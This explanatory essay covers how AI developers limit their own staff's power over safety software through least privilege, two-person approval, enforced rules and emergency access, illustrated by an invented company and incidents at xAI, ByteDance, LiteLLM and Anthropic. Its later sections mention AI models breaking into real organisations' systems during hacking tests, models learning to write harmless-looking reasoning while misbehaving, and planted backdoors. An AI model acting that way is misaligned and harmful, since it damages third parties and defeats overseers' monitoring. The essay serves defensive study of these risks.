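# Limits on the people who build AI systems: access, approval, tests and emergency powers

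## What software makes an AI system safe, and who can change it?

Companies that build AI systems limit what their own staff can do to the software that keeps those systems safe. They restrict who can open or edit certain files, require a second person to approve some changes, forbid engineers from switching off tests, and set rules for the rare occasions when someone urgently needs extra powers. Most of these limits are older than AI. Banks have one employee enter a payment and another confirm it, and the crews of American Minuteman missiles must turn two launch keys at once, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both.

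A modern AI system starts from a model, which in practice is a very large file of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training, in which a program repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures how far the output falls short of what the developers want, and adjusts the weights. Customers of a commercial chat assistant have no direct access to the weights. Their requests pass through other software that adds instructions, screens out dangerous subjects and keeps records, so the behaviour they see depends on both the weights and this software.

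In June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, launched two products built on the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards. Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks and run critical infrastructure. In Anthropic's own tests of hacking tasks, in which nobody tried to evade the safeguards, Fable 5 made no progress. Anthropic said Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model in the world. TechSpot reported that the company repeated the arrangement in September, releasing Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 from one model. The abilities the public can use in such a model depend heavily on software outside it, which engineers can change much faster than they can retrain the model.

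### The kinds of safety-relevant software

Safety-relevant software means the code, configuration, data and prompts that, if changed, could make an AI system more dangerous or hide that it is dangerous.

- Training code and reward definitions. In the later stages of training, developers score the model's answers, often with a second model called a reward model, and the training program adjusts the weights towards high-scoring answers. If a mistake in the scoring favours confident answers over honest ones, the model learns to bluff.
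- Safety classifiers. These are separate AI systems that detect requests for dangerous help and stop the main model from responding. If someone loosens a classifier, dangerous requests get through although the model is exactly what it was the day before.
- Test suites. A safety test is an automated check that must pass before a change, a training run or a release goes ahead. Weakening one makes nothing more dangerous at that moment, but the staff lose their warning about the next fault. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the American research organisation, puts evaluation processes beside training environments among the things to protect, so that faults do not spread into the live product.
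- System prompts. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the developer places ahead of every conversation. One bad line changes the behaviour that every user sees. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to Claude Code, its programming assistant, capping the text between the assistant's actions at 25 words; LeadDev reported that coding quality measurably fell until the company removed the line four days later.
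- Isolation settings for test environments. Developers try out risky abilities, such as hacking, on computers sealed off from the internet. With one network setting wrong, a practice attack can reach a real target.
- Monitoring. These programs record what the system does and alert staff to misuse. If somebody mutes an alert, the misuse carries on and nobody hears about it.
- Model weights. A person who alters the weights alters the model itself, and a person who copies them can run the model without the classifiers, prompts or monitoring. RAND recommends restricting access by role to reduce the risk of both theft and manipulation.

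*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST in July 2024, has a similar list. It recommends protecting source code, configuration, weights, training pipelines, reward models and test data, and storing reward models apart from the models they score. It also suggests that developers consider barring all human access to the weights. NIST says weights need particular care because ordinary engineering practice can track source code version by version, but the final weights exist only after training, and nobody can fully trace how each piece of data shaped them. The guidance covers development but not deployment or operation, which is a large gap because much of the work on system prompts and classifier settings happens in those stages.

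### One change, from a laptop to the public

Suppose an invented company, Pellworth, sells a chat assistant. The company runs a classifier to catch requests for weapons instructions. The classifier gives each request a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means almost certainly harmless, and the assistant refuses any request that scores below 0.90, the blocking threshold.

Ruth, an engineer on the product team, spends her mornings answering complaints from chemistry teachers and farmers whose questions the assistant has refused. Her grievance is fair. Anthropic acknowledged at the launch of Fable 5 that it had tuned its own safeguards cautiously and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they triggered on average in fewer than 5% of sessions. Ruth wants to lower Pellworth's threshold to 0.60. Requests that score 0.70 would then get an answer, including the few that come from people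 other than teachers and farmers.

Ruth proposes the change by editing one number in a configuration file on her laptop and submitting the edit to the project, which makes her a contributor. The edit doesn't affect any users yet. But Pellworth also has a control panel for changing live settings, and Ruth still has a login from an old project. She could type 0.60 there and skip every later step. Her login gives her what engineers call standing access, which is permission a person holds all the time, whether or not a task requires it. The panel is a bypass, a route that lets a permitted person skip a required check.

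If Ruth submits the proposal in the normal way, a continuous integration (CI) system automatically runs Pellworth's tests on it. One safety test sends the classifier 1,000 requests that specialists know to be dangerous, and the classifier must block at least 990. At the new threshold it blocks 930, so the test fails. Ruth can get past this test alone too, because the test is a file in the project. She could mark it to be skipped, or change 990 to 900 in the same proposal. Both count as disabling the test, which means deleting, skipping, loosening or overruling a safety test so that it no longer blocks anything. She might do it in good faith, believing that the 1,000 requests are out of date.

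Next, Ruth's colleague Owen reviews the proposal, which differs from the existing file by a single digit. His review protects users only if Pellworth requires it and he sees the version Pellworth releases. If Ruth can edit the proposal after he approves it, or approve it herself from a second account, she can still act alone. Owen may also read carefully and miss the problem. Anthropic found that one of the faults behind Claude Code's problems in spring 2026 had passed several human and automated code reviews, as well as unit tests, which check individual pieces of code.

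After the approval, a maintainer merges the proposal, which means accepting it into the main version of the code. Maintainers have the right to merge changes and to alter the project's settings. If Ruth is a maintainer, she may be able to merge without Owen's approval, or she can turn off the setting that requires it, merge, and turn it back on.

A build system then assembles the main version into a package that runs on Pellworth's servers. Whoever administers the build machine can put 0.60 into the package even though the code Owen approved has 0.90, so the servers would run a value he didn't approve.

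At release, staff copy the package to the servers, usually for a small share of users first so they can compare results before everyone gets it. A single release engineer could send it to everyone at once, or restore an old package with a looser threshold. Staged releases can also make the evidence harder to interpret. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes how three unrelated changes to Claude Code each reached a different slice of traffic on its own schedule, and users reported very different symptoms.

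Once the new threshold is live, Pellworth depends on its monitoring to catch problems. The number of weapons-related answers should rise and trigger an alert, unless the person who runs the alerts has muted it. Pellworth cannot rely on customers to report the problem, because teachers complain when the threshold is too strict, but nobody reports that the assistant gave too much help with explosives.

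### Least privilege and separation of duties

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for protecting stored information. One is that a system should refuse access unless somebody has granted it. Saltzer and Schroeder reasoned that a mistake that wrongly refuses access is soon noticed, whereas one that wrongly allows it may go unnoticed in normal use.

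Another of the eight principles is least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argued that this limits the damage an accident or error can do, and leaves investigators fewer programs to examine if someone misuses a privilege. Engineers now usually add that access should last only as long as the task. At Pellworth, Ruth would lose her login to the control panel when the old project ends, and would never have one for the build machine.

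Separation of duties comes from bookkeeping. David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, brought it into computer security in a 1987 paper that compared commercial with military security policies. They argued that businesses worry chiefly about fraud and error in their records, and guard against both by splitting an operation into parts and giving each part to a different person. In their example of a purchase, one employee authorises the order, others record the arrival of the goods and of the invoice, and yet another authorises payment. Several employees would have to conspire to make the company pay for goods that never arrived.

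Least privilege limits each person's access to what their job requires, while separation of duties prevents one person from completing a sensitive task alone. Pellworth could apply either without the other. If Ruth is the only engineer responsible for the classifier, from proposal to release, her job requires access to every step, so even strict least privilege would let her lower the threshold unaided. If instead every engineer can open and edit everything, but someone else must merge each change before it goes out, Ruth cannot finish the change alone. She can still read and copy the weights, because copying doesn't require a second person.

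Two-person approval, the simplest way to separate duties, requires a second authorised person to approve an action before it takes effect. Saltzer and Schroeder included a version of this among their principles, calling it separation of privilege and crediting it to an observation by Roger Needham in 1973. If a mechanism needs two keys, its owner can give them to different people, and then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise what it protects. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons. The *Issue Brief* on security practices from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, distinguishes quorum-based access, where two or more administrators with the same kind of power must cooperate on a critical task, from separation of duties, where different people or teams hold different parts of the work. Two maintainers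 from Ruth's own team would satisfy a quorum. A rule that the product team proposes thresholds and a safety team approves them separates duties more thoroughly, since the safety team does not answer the complaints.

An audit log records who did what and when, and the people it records cannot alter it. Accountants kept such trails on paper. Clark and Wilson applied the practice to computers by requiring a log that programs could add to but not delete from, with enough detail to reconstruct each operation. If Ruth types 0.60 into the control panel, the log won't stop her, but it lets somebody find out that she did it, provided that the login was hers. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a "principal", the entity that receives a permission, as the unit of accountability in a computer system. If six engineers share one login, the log can show only that one of them made the change. Logs can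 cover reading as well as editing. When Anthropic began to keep business customers' traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, it promised to log all human access to the data.

### Written rules and enforced rules

Pellworth's handbook might already state that a second engineer must approve any change to a safety classifier. But if Ruth can merge without approval, whether she follows the rule depends on her remembering it, agreeing that it applies to a one-digit edit, and having time that afternoon. An enforced rule is a software setting that keeps the merge button disabled until Owen has approved. Engineers configure such settings in the code repository, which stores the project's code and its history.

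Written rules are still useful. Saltzer and Schroeder used the word "prescript" for a rule that a person must follow before getting access, and they valued such rules because they give someone a chance to judge whether the access is needed. Software cannot easily judge whether Ruth's reasons are good. It can check that a named colleague has approved her request, but not whether he thought about it first. A company that wants Owen's judgment needs both a software setting that makes Ruth ask him and a written rule so that he knows what to look for.

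Enforcement also has to cover every way of changing the system. Another of the 1975 principles requires a system to check every access to every object, and Saltzer and Schroeder applied it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. At Pellworth, those are the times when someone is most likely to open the control panel or ask for emergency access, which is temporary extra permission for urgent cases, recorded and reviewed afterwards. If the repository requires two approvals and the panel requires none, engineers can avoid the two-person rule by using the panel.

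Somebody also has to be able to change the rule. The 1975 glossary describes two ways to control who can. Under self control, each permission includes a list of the people who may change it. Under hierarchical control, a separate permission governs each permission, forming a tree with somebody at the top. Code repositories commonly give the power to change permissions to maintainers or administrators. At Pellworth, the setting that requires Owen's approval is therefore safety-relevant software too. A maintainer who can switch it off without anyone else's agreement has as much power over the threshold as one who can edit the threshold directly.

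## Why limit developers who mean well?

Ruth, Owen and Pellworth's maintainers all want the assistant to be safe, and none of the limits on them depends on doubting that. The usual reasons for the limits are honest mistakes, stolen accounts, deadlines, each engineer's narrow view of a large system, the needs of outsiders, and pressure from managers. These reasons don't all support the same limits, and one supports giving engineers wider access in one respect.

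### Honest mistakes

James Reason, a psychologist who studied industrial accidents, distinguished two ways of managing error in *Human error* (2000). A manager who takes the person approach traces a mistake to the forgetfulness or inattention of whoever made it, and tells the staff to be more careful. A manager who takes the system approach expects competent people to err and changes the conditions they work in. Reason and Alan Hobbs also wrote a list of principles for aircraft maintenance, which opens with the claim that error is universal and "not a moral issue" (reprinted by the consultancy Aerossurance in *James Reason’s 12 Principles of Error Management*).

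Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, count at least two incidents in which Anthropic accidentally trained models against their chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before answering. Staff read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. If training penalises what a model writes there, the model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning while still misbehaving. The incidents affected three Claude models, and Anthropic said it was unsure how much the reasoning of one of them, Mythos Preview, had changed.

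Running that training was presumably the engineers' job, so giving fewer people access would not have stopped them. An automatic check on what the training program could see might have stopped them. The same goes for deliberate changes that somebody thinks will help, such as the unreviewed prompt changes that altered the answers of xAI's chatbot Grok in 2025.

### Stolen accounts

If a thief logs in as Ruth, the thief gets the same access to Pellworth's servers as she has. However honest Ruth is, her permissions set the limit on the damage. If Pellworth has cancelled her old login to the control panel, the thief can't lower the threshold there. If a merge needs Owen's approval, the thief needs Owen's account as well. The same limits help when somebody blackmails Ruth. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers tell regulators whether employees learn to recognise phishing (messages that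 trick people into giving up passwords) and coercion, and whether those who think they are being targeted can report it in confidence.

A well-funded intelligence service may still get through. Delaney and colleagues quote Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company says its current security standard doesn't cover "sophisticated insiders". Attackers can also concentrate on the few people on a short access list. But Pellworth can watch ten accounts closely and issue ten people with physical security keys, and it probably can't do as much for 200.

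### How much does a shorter list help?

Suppose, for illustration, that each person who can change Pellworth's threshold has a 0.5% chance each year of making a harmful mistake or having their account stolen. If these chances are independent, the chance that all 200 people get through a year without an incident is 0.995^200, or about 37%, which leaves about a 63% chance of at least one incident. With ten people, the chance of at least one incident is about 5%.

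| People with access | Chance of at least one incident in a year | Chance of two or more people having one |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 63% | 26% |
| 10 | 5% | 0.1% |

If the true rate were 0.1% per person, the chance of at least one incident would fall to 18% for the long list and 1% for the short one, which is still a wide gap.

Independence means that one person's incident doesn't change the chance of anyone else's. A phishing email sent to all staff, a misleading manual or a launch week that exhausts everyone breaks this assumption. In the extreme case, where every incident hits everybody at once, the chance of an incident is 0.5% a year however many people have access, but each incident affects all 200 accounts. Shared causes therefore make incidents less frequent than the table suggests, but more severe. They also weaken two-person approval. If thefts are independent, a thief has about a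 0.1% chance of getting any two of ten accounts in the same year. But if one email fools both Ruth and Owen, the second account adds hardly any protection.

The calculation also assumes that the risk comes from having access, not from using it. That is roughly right for theft, but mistakes depend more on how many changes people make. If ten engineers take over the work of 200, each makes twenty times as many changes. If the whole 0.5% risk came from such mistakes, each of the ten would have about a 10% chance of causing an incident, and the chance of at least one incident would be 65%, no better than before. A short access list keeps out thieves and colleagues who don't need to change the threshold, but Pellworth also needs tests and a second reader to catch mistakes in necessary work.

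### Deadlines and rivalry

Reason used "violation" to mean a deliberate departure from a safety rule, usually by someone who intends no harm. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, a chapter of *The Human Contribution*, he sorted violations largely by motive. Routine violations are habitual corner-cutting, as when walkers wear a muddy track across a park because the path takes longer. People commit optimising violations for excitement or to relieve boredom, as when a ship's officer passes close to another vessel to show off.

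Necessary violations, which Reason also called situational, happen when the rules leave no permitted way to do the job. British Rail forbade shunters to stand between wagons while an engine pushed them together, but some couplings were too short to fasten except at the moment of contact, when the buffers were compressed. Shunters stood between the wagons anyway, and some of them died every year. Reason also described exceptional violations, which people commit in unfamiliar situations. For example, the operators at Chernobyl shut down one safety system after another to finish a test, apparently without understanding the physics of the reactor.

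At Pellworth, an engineer commits a routine violation by skipping a slow test out of habit, and an optimising violation by pushing a change straight to the live servers to prove that he can. A team commits a necessary violation if it disables a broken safety test because the release system offers no other way to ship an urgent fix. An enforced limit stops all three violations, but the team still has an urgent fix to ship and will look for a bypass. Reason observed that people who first break a rule out of necessity often find the forbidden way easier and keep using it. Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, in *Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances*, attributes most rule-breaking to a desire to complete the task.

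Threats of punishment don't seem to do much to prevent rule-breaking. Reason reported a study of 182 operators on a North Sea platform, in which four factors accounted for 64% of the variation in rule-breaking: whether workers expected to break rules, whether a shortcut was available, how skilled they felt, and how well managers had planned the job. Supervision and punishment on their own accounted for 20%, and adding them to the four factors raised the total only to 67%. The 64% is partly circular, since one of the factors is the worker's own expectation of breaking rules, and the study covered a single platform. Still, the result favours closing off shortcuts over punishing workers who take them.

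People can also drift into danger without breaking any rule. On 28 January 1986 NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger at 36°F, although engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built its booster rockets, had advised against launching below 53°F. The rubber O-rings that sealed a booster joint failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven crew. The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find that managers had knowingly broken rules. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, recounts learning from the archive that the actions she had thought were violations followed NASA's procedures. When a flight came back with damaged O-rings, engineers treated the damage as a warning, analysed it, and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. The next safe return became a precedent for accepting more risk. The engineers who argued against the final launch had written the earlier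 assessments.

Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance: people inside an organisation gradually come to accept as normal what an outsider would consider unsafe. Concerns about money and schedules kept it going. One manager told her that he had spent far more time on faulty parachutes than on the joints, because a sunken booster cost far more than an eroded O-ring.

Pellworth could drift in the same way. Suppose a rival releases a more permissive assistant, and Ruth's team lowers the threshold from 0.90 to 0.87. Nothing bad happens, so 0.85 looks like a small step from 0.87. If only the safety team can waive a floor of 0.90, Ruth's team has to justify each reduction against the original figure rather than last month's. If the safety team's bonuses depend on the same launch, it will probably let the floor drop too.

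### Harmless changes that combine

Suppose Ruth lowers the threshold only for accounts marked as schools. An engineer on the sign-up team lets new users tick "school" without proof, to shorten the form. A third engineer mutes the weapons alert for school accounts because chemistry teachers keep setting it off. Each change is reasonable given what its author knows. Together they let anyone who ticks "school" ask about explosives without setting off the alert.

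Disasters often have many causes, each necessary and none sufficient. Reason (1990) attributed several accidents to such combinations in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*. The ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge in March 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. Two officers were covering three jobs, the captain assumed the doors were shut unless somebody told him otherwise, and the management had refused to pay for warning lights on the bridge. Delaney and colleagues worry that something similar could happen more slowly inside AI companies, as small additions of tools and abilities make an internal system much riskier than the one the staff assessed. They want a report every three months even when no single change seems to justify one.

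Least privilege can make this problem worse, because an engineer who can open only her own files cannot notice what the sign-up team has done. Vaughan coined "structural secrecy" to describe how NASA's division of work hid the seriousness of the O-ring problem, even though everyone knew about the damage. Pellworth should let most engineers read the safety configuration but only a few change it. The weights are an exception, since anyone who can read them can copy them.

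### What an outsider can check

A regulator has no good way to find out whether a developer means well. Delaney and colleagues divide the evidence about insiders into means, motive and opportunity. A company can offer background checks and records of past security violations as evidence about motive, but Delaney and colleagues concede that even the best vetting misses some foreign agents. They can ask for firmer facts about opportunity: roughly how many people hold each level of access, how many can use versions of a model with reduced safety filters, whether the company logs every use, and which operations need more than one person's authorisation. They want companies to send these details to regulators in confidence, because publishing them would help a malicious insider.

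A count of people with access shows that a limit exists but doesn't show whether it works. Delaney and colleagues therefore also ask for the results of tests in which attackers try to get past the controls, and they would trust a company's paperwork less after a breach. Even a limit that works perfectly ensures only that the right people agree to a change, so Ruth and a safety engineer could follow every rule and still approve 0.60.

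### Saying no to a manager

The night before a launch, Pellworth's head of product asks Ruth to skip the failing safety test. If she can skip it, she has to refuse him personally, and she may be marked down for it at her next review. If she can't, he gains nothing by pressuring her. The economist Thomas Schelling explained the secret ballot the same way in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), writing that a voter who cannot prove how he voted "is stripped of his power to be intimidated".

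Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described a buyer's agent whose board has authorised $16,000 for a house and cannot meet again for months, so the seller has no reason to press the agent for more. Schelling also pointed out that the other side can try to get around such a limit by going to whoever has the power to lift it. If pressing Ruth doesn't work, the head of product will try the maintainer who controls the setting. Ruth stays protected only if that maintainer doesn't report to him, or if changing the setting is slow and visible to people he has no authority over.

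The head of product might want the limit himself in a calmer month. Precommitment means restricting one's own later choices because one expects to choose badly. The standard example is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. *Ulysses Revisited*, the opening part of the social theorist Jon Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), describes how people bind themselves against passion and changes in what they want by removing an option, penalizing it, or delaying it. *The intimate contest for self-command* (Schelling, 1980) gives everyday examples, including a company dining room that took lunch orders at 9:30, soon after breakfast, when food was least tempting. Pellworth does much the same if it fixes its June release standard in January or makes every request to loosen a classifier wait a day.

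Elster later came to doubt that people use constitutions to bind themselves. He quoted the historian Jens Arup Seip, who said that in politics people never try to bind themselves, "only to bind others". Elster found that too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view, and he pointed out that Ulysses also put wax in his rowers' ears, restricting them as well as himself. A chief executive who imposes two-person approval on the engineers but keeps an administrator's login for himself has restricted only the engineers.

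Krzysztof Pelc, a professor of international relations at Oxford, asks his students how the sailors know which Ulysses to trust (Pelc 2026). In Homer the answer is easy, because Ulysses has ordered the crew to tie him tighter if he begs. But an earlier decision isn't always the wiser one. As a boy, Schelling dreamed of Antarctica and went to bed with one blanket too few to toughen himself. He made this choice each evening while he was warm, then woke up cold and cursed himself for it. People who write release rules when there is little pressure also leave the discomfort to somebody else. Their rule should prevail when a later request to set it aside comes from pressure they foresaw, but they need a way to reconsider when the request comes from something nobody knew when the rule was written.

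### Objections

Some engineers object that whoever understands a system best should make the decisions about it and answer for the results. On this view, Ruth should set the classifier's threshold herself. Reason partly supports them. He thought no rulebook could cover every hazard, and he wanted companies to train front-line supervisors to use their own judgement, as the German army trained junior commanders to pursue a goal without waiting for orders. Under two-person approval, Ruth still works out what the threshold should be, but she can't change it without Owen's approval. If Owen knows much less than she does, though, his approval adds almost no protection, and each may rely on the other to be careful. The objection therefore holds wherever only one person understands a system. In that case Pellworth has to train a second person, which is expensive.

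Others say that distrust drives good people out. Engineers who work on AI safety can work elsewhere, and some will take a locked control panel as an insult. Reason also warned that clumsy procedures damage trust and so tempt people to break the rules. Nobody knows how many people leave over such limits. Bank clerks rarely take dual control as an accusation, presumably because it applies to the branch manager too. It also spares honest clerks some suspicion when money goes missing. The complaint is fair when a company applies the limits to junior staff but exempts senior staff.

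Rules also fail in cases that nobody foresaw. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform on 6 July 1988, the emergency procedure required the crew to gather near the galley, high on the platform and in the path of a later fireball. Most of those who followed it died, while some divers who climbed down instead reached a rescue boat. Mascini examined why operators at a coke factory regularly broke safety rules, and argued against treating a violation as an error merely because an accident followed.

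Even the classic example of a binding law shows how such a law can do harm. In the part of *Ulysses Unbound* on constitutions, Elster quotes Spinoza, who admired the Persians because their kings could not repeal a law once they had made it. Spinoza's source is the sixth chapter of the Book of Daniel, in which officials manoeuvre King Darius into signing a decree that then forces him to throw Daniel, whom he wants to save, to the lions.

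Pellworth can avoid most of this by letting any engineer raise the threshold or take the assistant offline alone, and requiring a second person only to lower the threshold. Unlike the men on Piper Alpha, someone who wants a looser threshold can usually wait an hour. But a faulty classifier might start refusing everyone who asks how to treat an overdose, and fixing that can't wait. The objection still stands, so a company that adopts strict limits needs some form of emergency access.

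Finally, controls can become a formality. NASA had a four-level review before each launch, adversarial in form and open to all. At the lowest level, engineers argued all day over thick packages of charts. By the top level, the material had shrunk to two pages and the review to ten minutes. Vaughan concluded that the process approved the drift it should have stopped. In 2003, seventeen years after Challenger, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia and another seven people. Vaughan served on the board that investigated. A woman at a NASA lunch afterwards told her in tears, "I can't believe we did this again," according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

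Elsewhere, staff work around the paperwork. Reason described a survey at a large petrochemical plant in north-west England, where 56% of operators and 51% of managers used private notes instead of the official procedures. Approvals also take time, so each pointless one gives engineers another reason to look for a way around them.

Enforcing the rules in software meets part of this objection, because a disabled merge button blocks a change whether or not anyone believes in the rule. But Owen can still start approving changes by reflex, and Pellworth won't learn that from its logs. It could plant bad proposals in the queue, count how many the reviewers catch, and drop the approval steps that never catch any. The Irish regulator recommends removing unnecessary rules for a similar reason. If Owen knows that some proposals are planted, he is more likely to stop at a one-digit change and ask what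 it does.

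## What has gone wrong when too few people checked a change?

Twice in the first half of 2025, someone at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, without a colleague's approval. Users saw the results on X, the social network where Grok answers questions.

### Two prompt edits at xAI

In February 2025, one xAI employee could rewrite Grok's system prompt and release the new version to the public without anyone else's approval. The employee added an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said the employee made a change they "thought would help without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He didn't mention any software that should have required the employee to get confirmation.

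Users found the line because xAI let them read Grok's prompt, and the company removed it once they complained. Babuschkin took this as evidence that the system was working. He had a point, since a hidden prompt would have kept the edit secret for longer, but users could only catch the edit after it had gone live. Babuschkin also said that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", an example of what Reason called the person approach to error. He announced no new rule for prompt changes, so outsiders had no new safeguard to check.

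At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. Grok began adding remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a widely disputed claim, to replies about baseball, video games and the name of a streaming service. In an Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2025), Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, inferred from the near-identical answers that someone had hard-coded the response. She thought that person had mistakenly made it appear far more often than intended. If she was right, an edit that affected only questions about South Africa might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

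xAI said the edit broke its internal policies and that someone had "circumvented" its existing code review process for prompts. So by May the company had a review process, and one person could still get around it. xAI didn't explain how. VentureBeat pointed out that the company gave no names and no technical detail about what had changed or how it got past approval. The missing detail decides what the right repair would be. If the review rule was only a written one, xAI needed software to enforce it. If software already enforced it, the employee must have had either an administrator's powers or another route to the live prompt, like Ruth's control panel, and xAI needed to take those away.

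The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code, so that the public could review every change. It also promised to add checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review, and to staff a monitoring team around the clock to catch bad answers that automated systems missed.

### Did xAI keep its promises?

Within eight weeks of these promises, at about 11 p.m. on 7 July 2025, xAI updated some code that feeds into the Grok bot on X. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said the update brought back a set of old instructions, including one telling Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update stayed live for 16 hours before xAI switched the bot off.

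In a longer version of the statement, reposted by the website *groks instructies*, xAI described the tests it runs before it releases changes to Grok or connects a new model to it. It didn't say whether anyone had run those tests on the July update, or whether a second person had approved it. Either nobody approved the update, in which case xAI had broken its promise, or a reviewer approved it without noticing that the code change would also change the prompt. The May promise covered edits to the prompt, but in July the prompt changed because of an edit to the code, and a review rule for one file doesn't cover the other files that can alter what the model reads.

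The promised monitoring did not work much better. xAI wrote that it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, and it disabled the bot at 3:13 that afternoon. A team on duty all night should have had a chance to see them sooner. xAI then said it had added more monitoring and "pre-release processes", but it described neither, so outsiders cannot check them.

Of xAI's promises, publishing its prompts was the easiest for outsiders to test. Simon Willison, a software developer who follows system prompts closely, searched the history of the published prompts for the instruction that xAI blamed. *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* reports that it wasn't there. Two days earlier, in an entry now among his *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, he had guessed that a different line was at fault, one telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. If xAI's account is right,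 he picked the wrong line because the right one was missing from the public copy. xAI updated that copy by hand, and Willison recommended updating it automatically whenever a new prompt went live.

Willison's notes also include an objection to xAI's explanation from Ian Bicking, another developer. Bicking argued that nobody can make other companies' models racist by adjusting a system prompt, so a bad line in xAI's prompt can't fully explain what happened. If he was right, strict prompt review would have addressed only part of the problem, and the rest lay in how xAI trained the model.

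xAI kept publishing its prompts for a while, and posted further fixes to them on GitHub in mid-July. *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, recorded in November that xAI regularly released its prompts, and it listed five groups of them. It isn't a close audit, since it dates the February 2025 edit to 2024 and doesn't compare the published text with the prompts in use.

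After that, xAI seems to have stopped publishing updates to Grok's prompts. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an automated tracker's page on the repository, showed at the end of May 2026 that the last change was six months old. It is unlikely that xAI left the prompts alone for that long. A tracker is weak evidence, but Willison also wrote in 2026 that Anthropic was the only major AI company publishing the prompts of its chat products. The repository could never have confirmed the promise that employees can't change a prompt without review, because a copy that somebody updates by hand doesn't show who approved the original.

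### A saboteur and a stolen account

The February employee at xAI apparently meant to help. By contrast, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, said in October 2024 that an intern had maliciously interfered with the training runs of a research project, and that it had dismissed him in August. It said its commercial models were unaffected and that online claims of 8,000 disrupted processors and tens of millions of dollars in losses were seriously exaggerated. It later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

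ByteDance said little about what the intern could do alone, which matters to anyone trying to prevent a repeat. His code could affect his colleagues' training runs, so either his permissions were wider than his job required or nobody had to approve what he ran. The steps ByteDance made public were to dismiss him, report him to his university and sue him. Those steps may deter other interns, but they don't show whether another intern could do the same thing. Most of this account also comes from ByteDance, which is suing him.

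Sabotage that breaks a training run leaves a broken run to investigate, but a saboteur could instead plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model meets a particular trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on a multi-year American intelligence programme to find and remove such backdoors. It concludes that defenders who find a backdoor cannot be certain they have removed all of it, and that older detection methods are inadequate for large language models. Having a second person check the training code and data before the run is therefore safer than inspecting the model afterwards.

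In March 2026 attackers used a maintainer's stolen credentials to publish two tampered versions of LiteLLM, an open-source library that many AI applications use to send requests to different companies' models. The added code stole passwords and keys from machines that installed it. The attackers uploaded the versions directly to PyPI, the public registry from which developers download Python packages, so the altered code never went through the project's review or tests. The maintainers traced the credential theft to a compromised security scanner in their CI system. They withdrew the versions, replaced the credentials and brought in outside investigators.

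If PyPI had required two maintainers to approve each upload, the thief would have needed a second maintainer's account. Replacing the credentials keeps that thief out, but another thief could still publish a release with a single stolen credential. Users of the library can see that the bad versions are gone, but they can't easily find out how many people must now approve a release.

### Anthropic's test machines

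Anthropic tests whether its models can hack by giving them made-up targets on computers that are supposed to be sealed off from the internet. An outside partner, Irregular, built some of these environments. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of the computers had been online all along, although it had told the models they had no internet access. Claude models reached the internet and broke into the real systems of three organisations.

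Neither company knew about the internet connection. A correction to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes it to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner. One company built the environment and the other ran the tests, but separating duties this way protects against a mistake only if the second company checks the first's work. Here each company could assume that the other had dealt with the connection, and dividing the work may have made it easier for both to overlook it.

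Staff could therefore start a hacking test on a machine whose isolation nobody had properly verified. Anthropic said it might have caught the problem by carefully testing every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs while the tests ran, and reading the transcripts or network records more thoroughly afterwards. The company had also removed the classifiers and monitoring that normally guard against misuse, to measure what the models could do without them. That is a sensible way to run such a test, but it left the isolation as nearly the only protection for other people's computers. Anthropic acknowledged that the method is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

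The company looked for such incidents only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure on 21 July. It began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and had found the three incidents by 24 July. They involved six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. By the end of July it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

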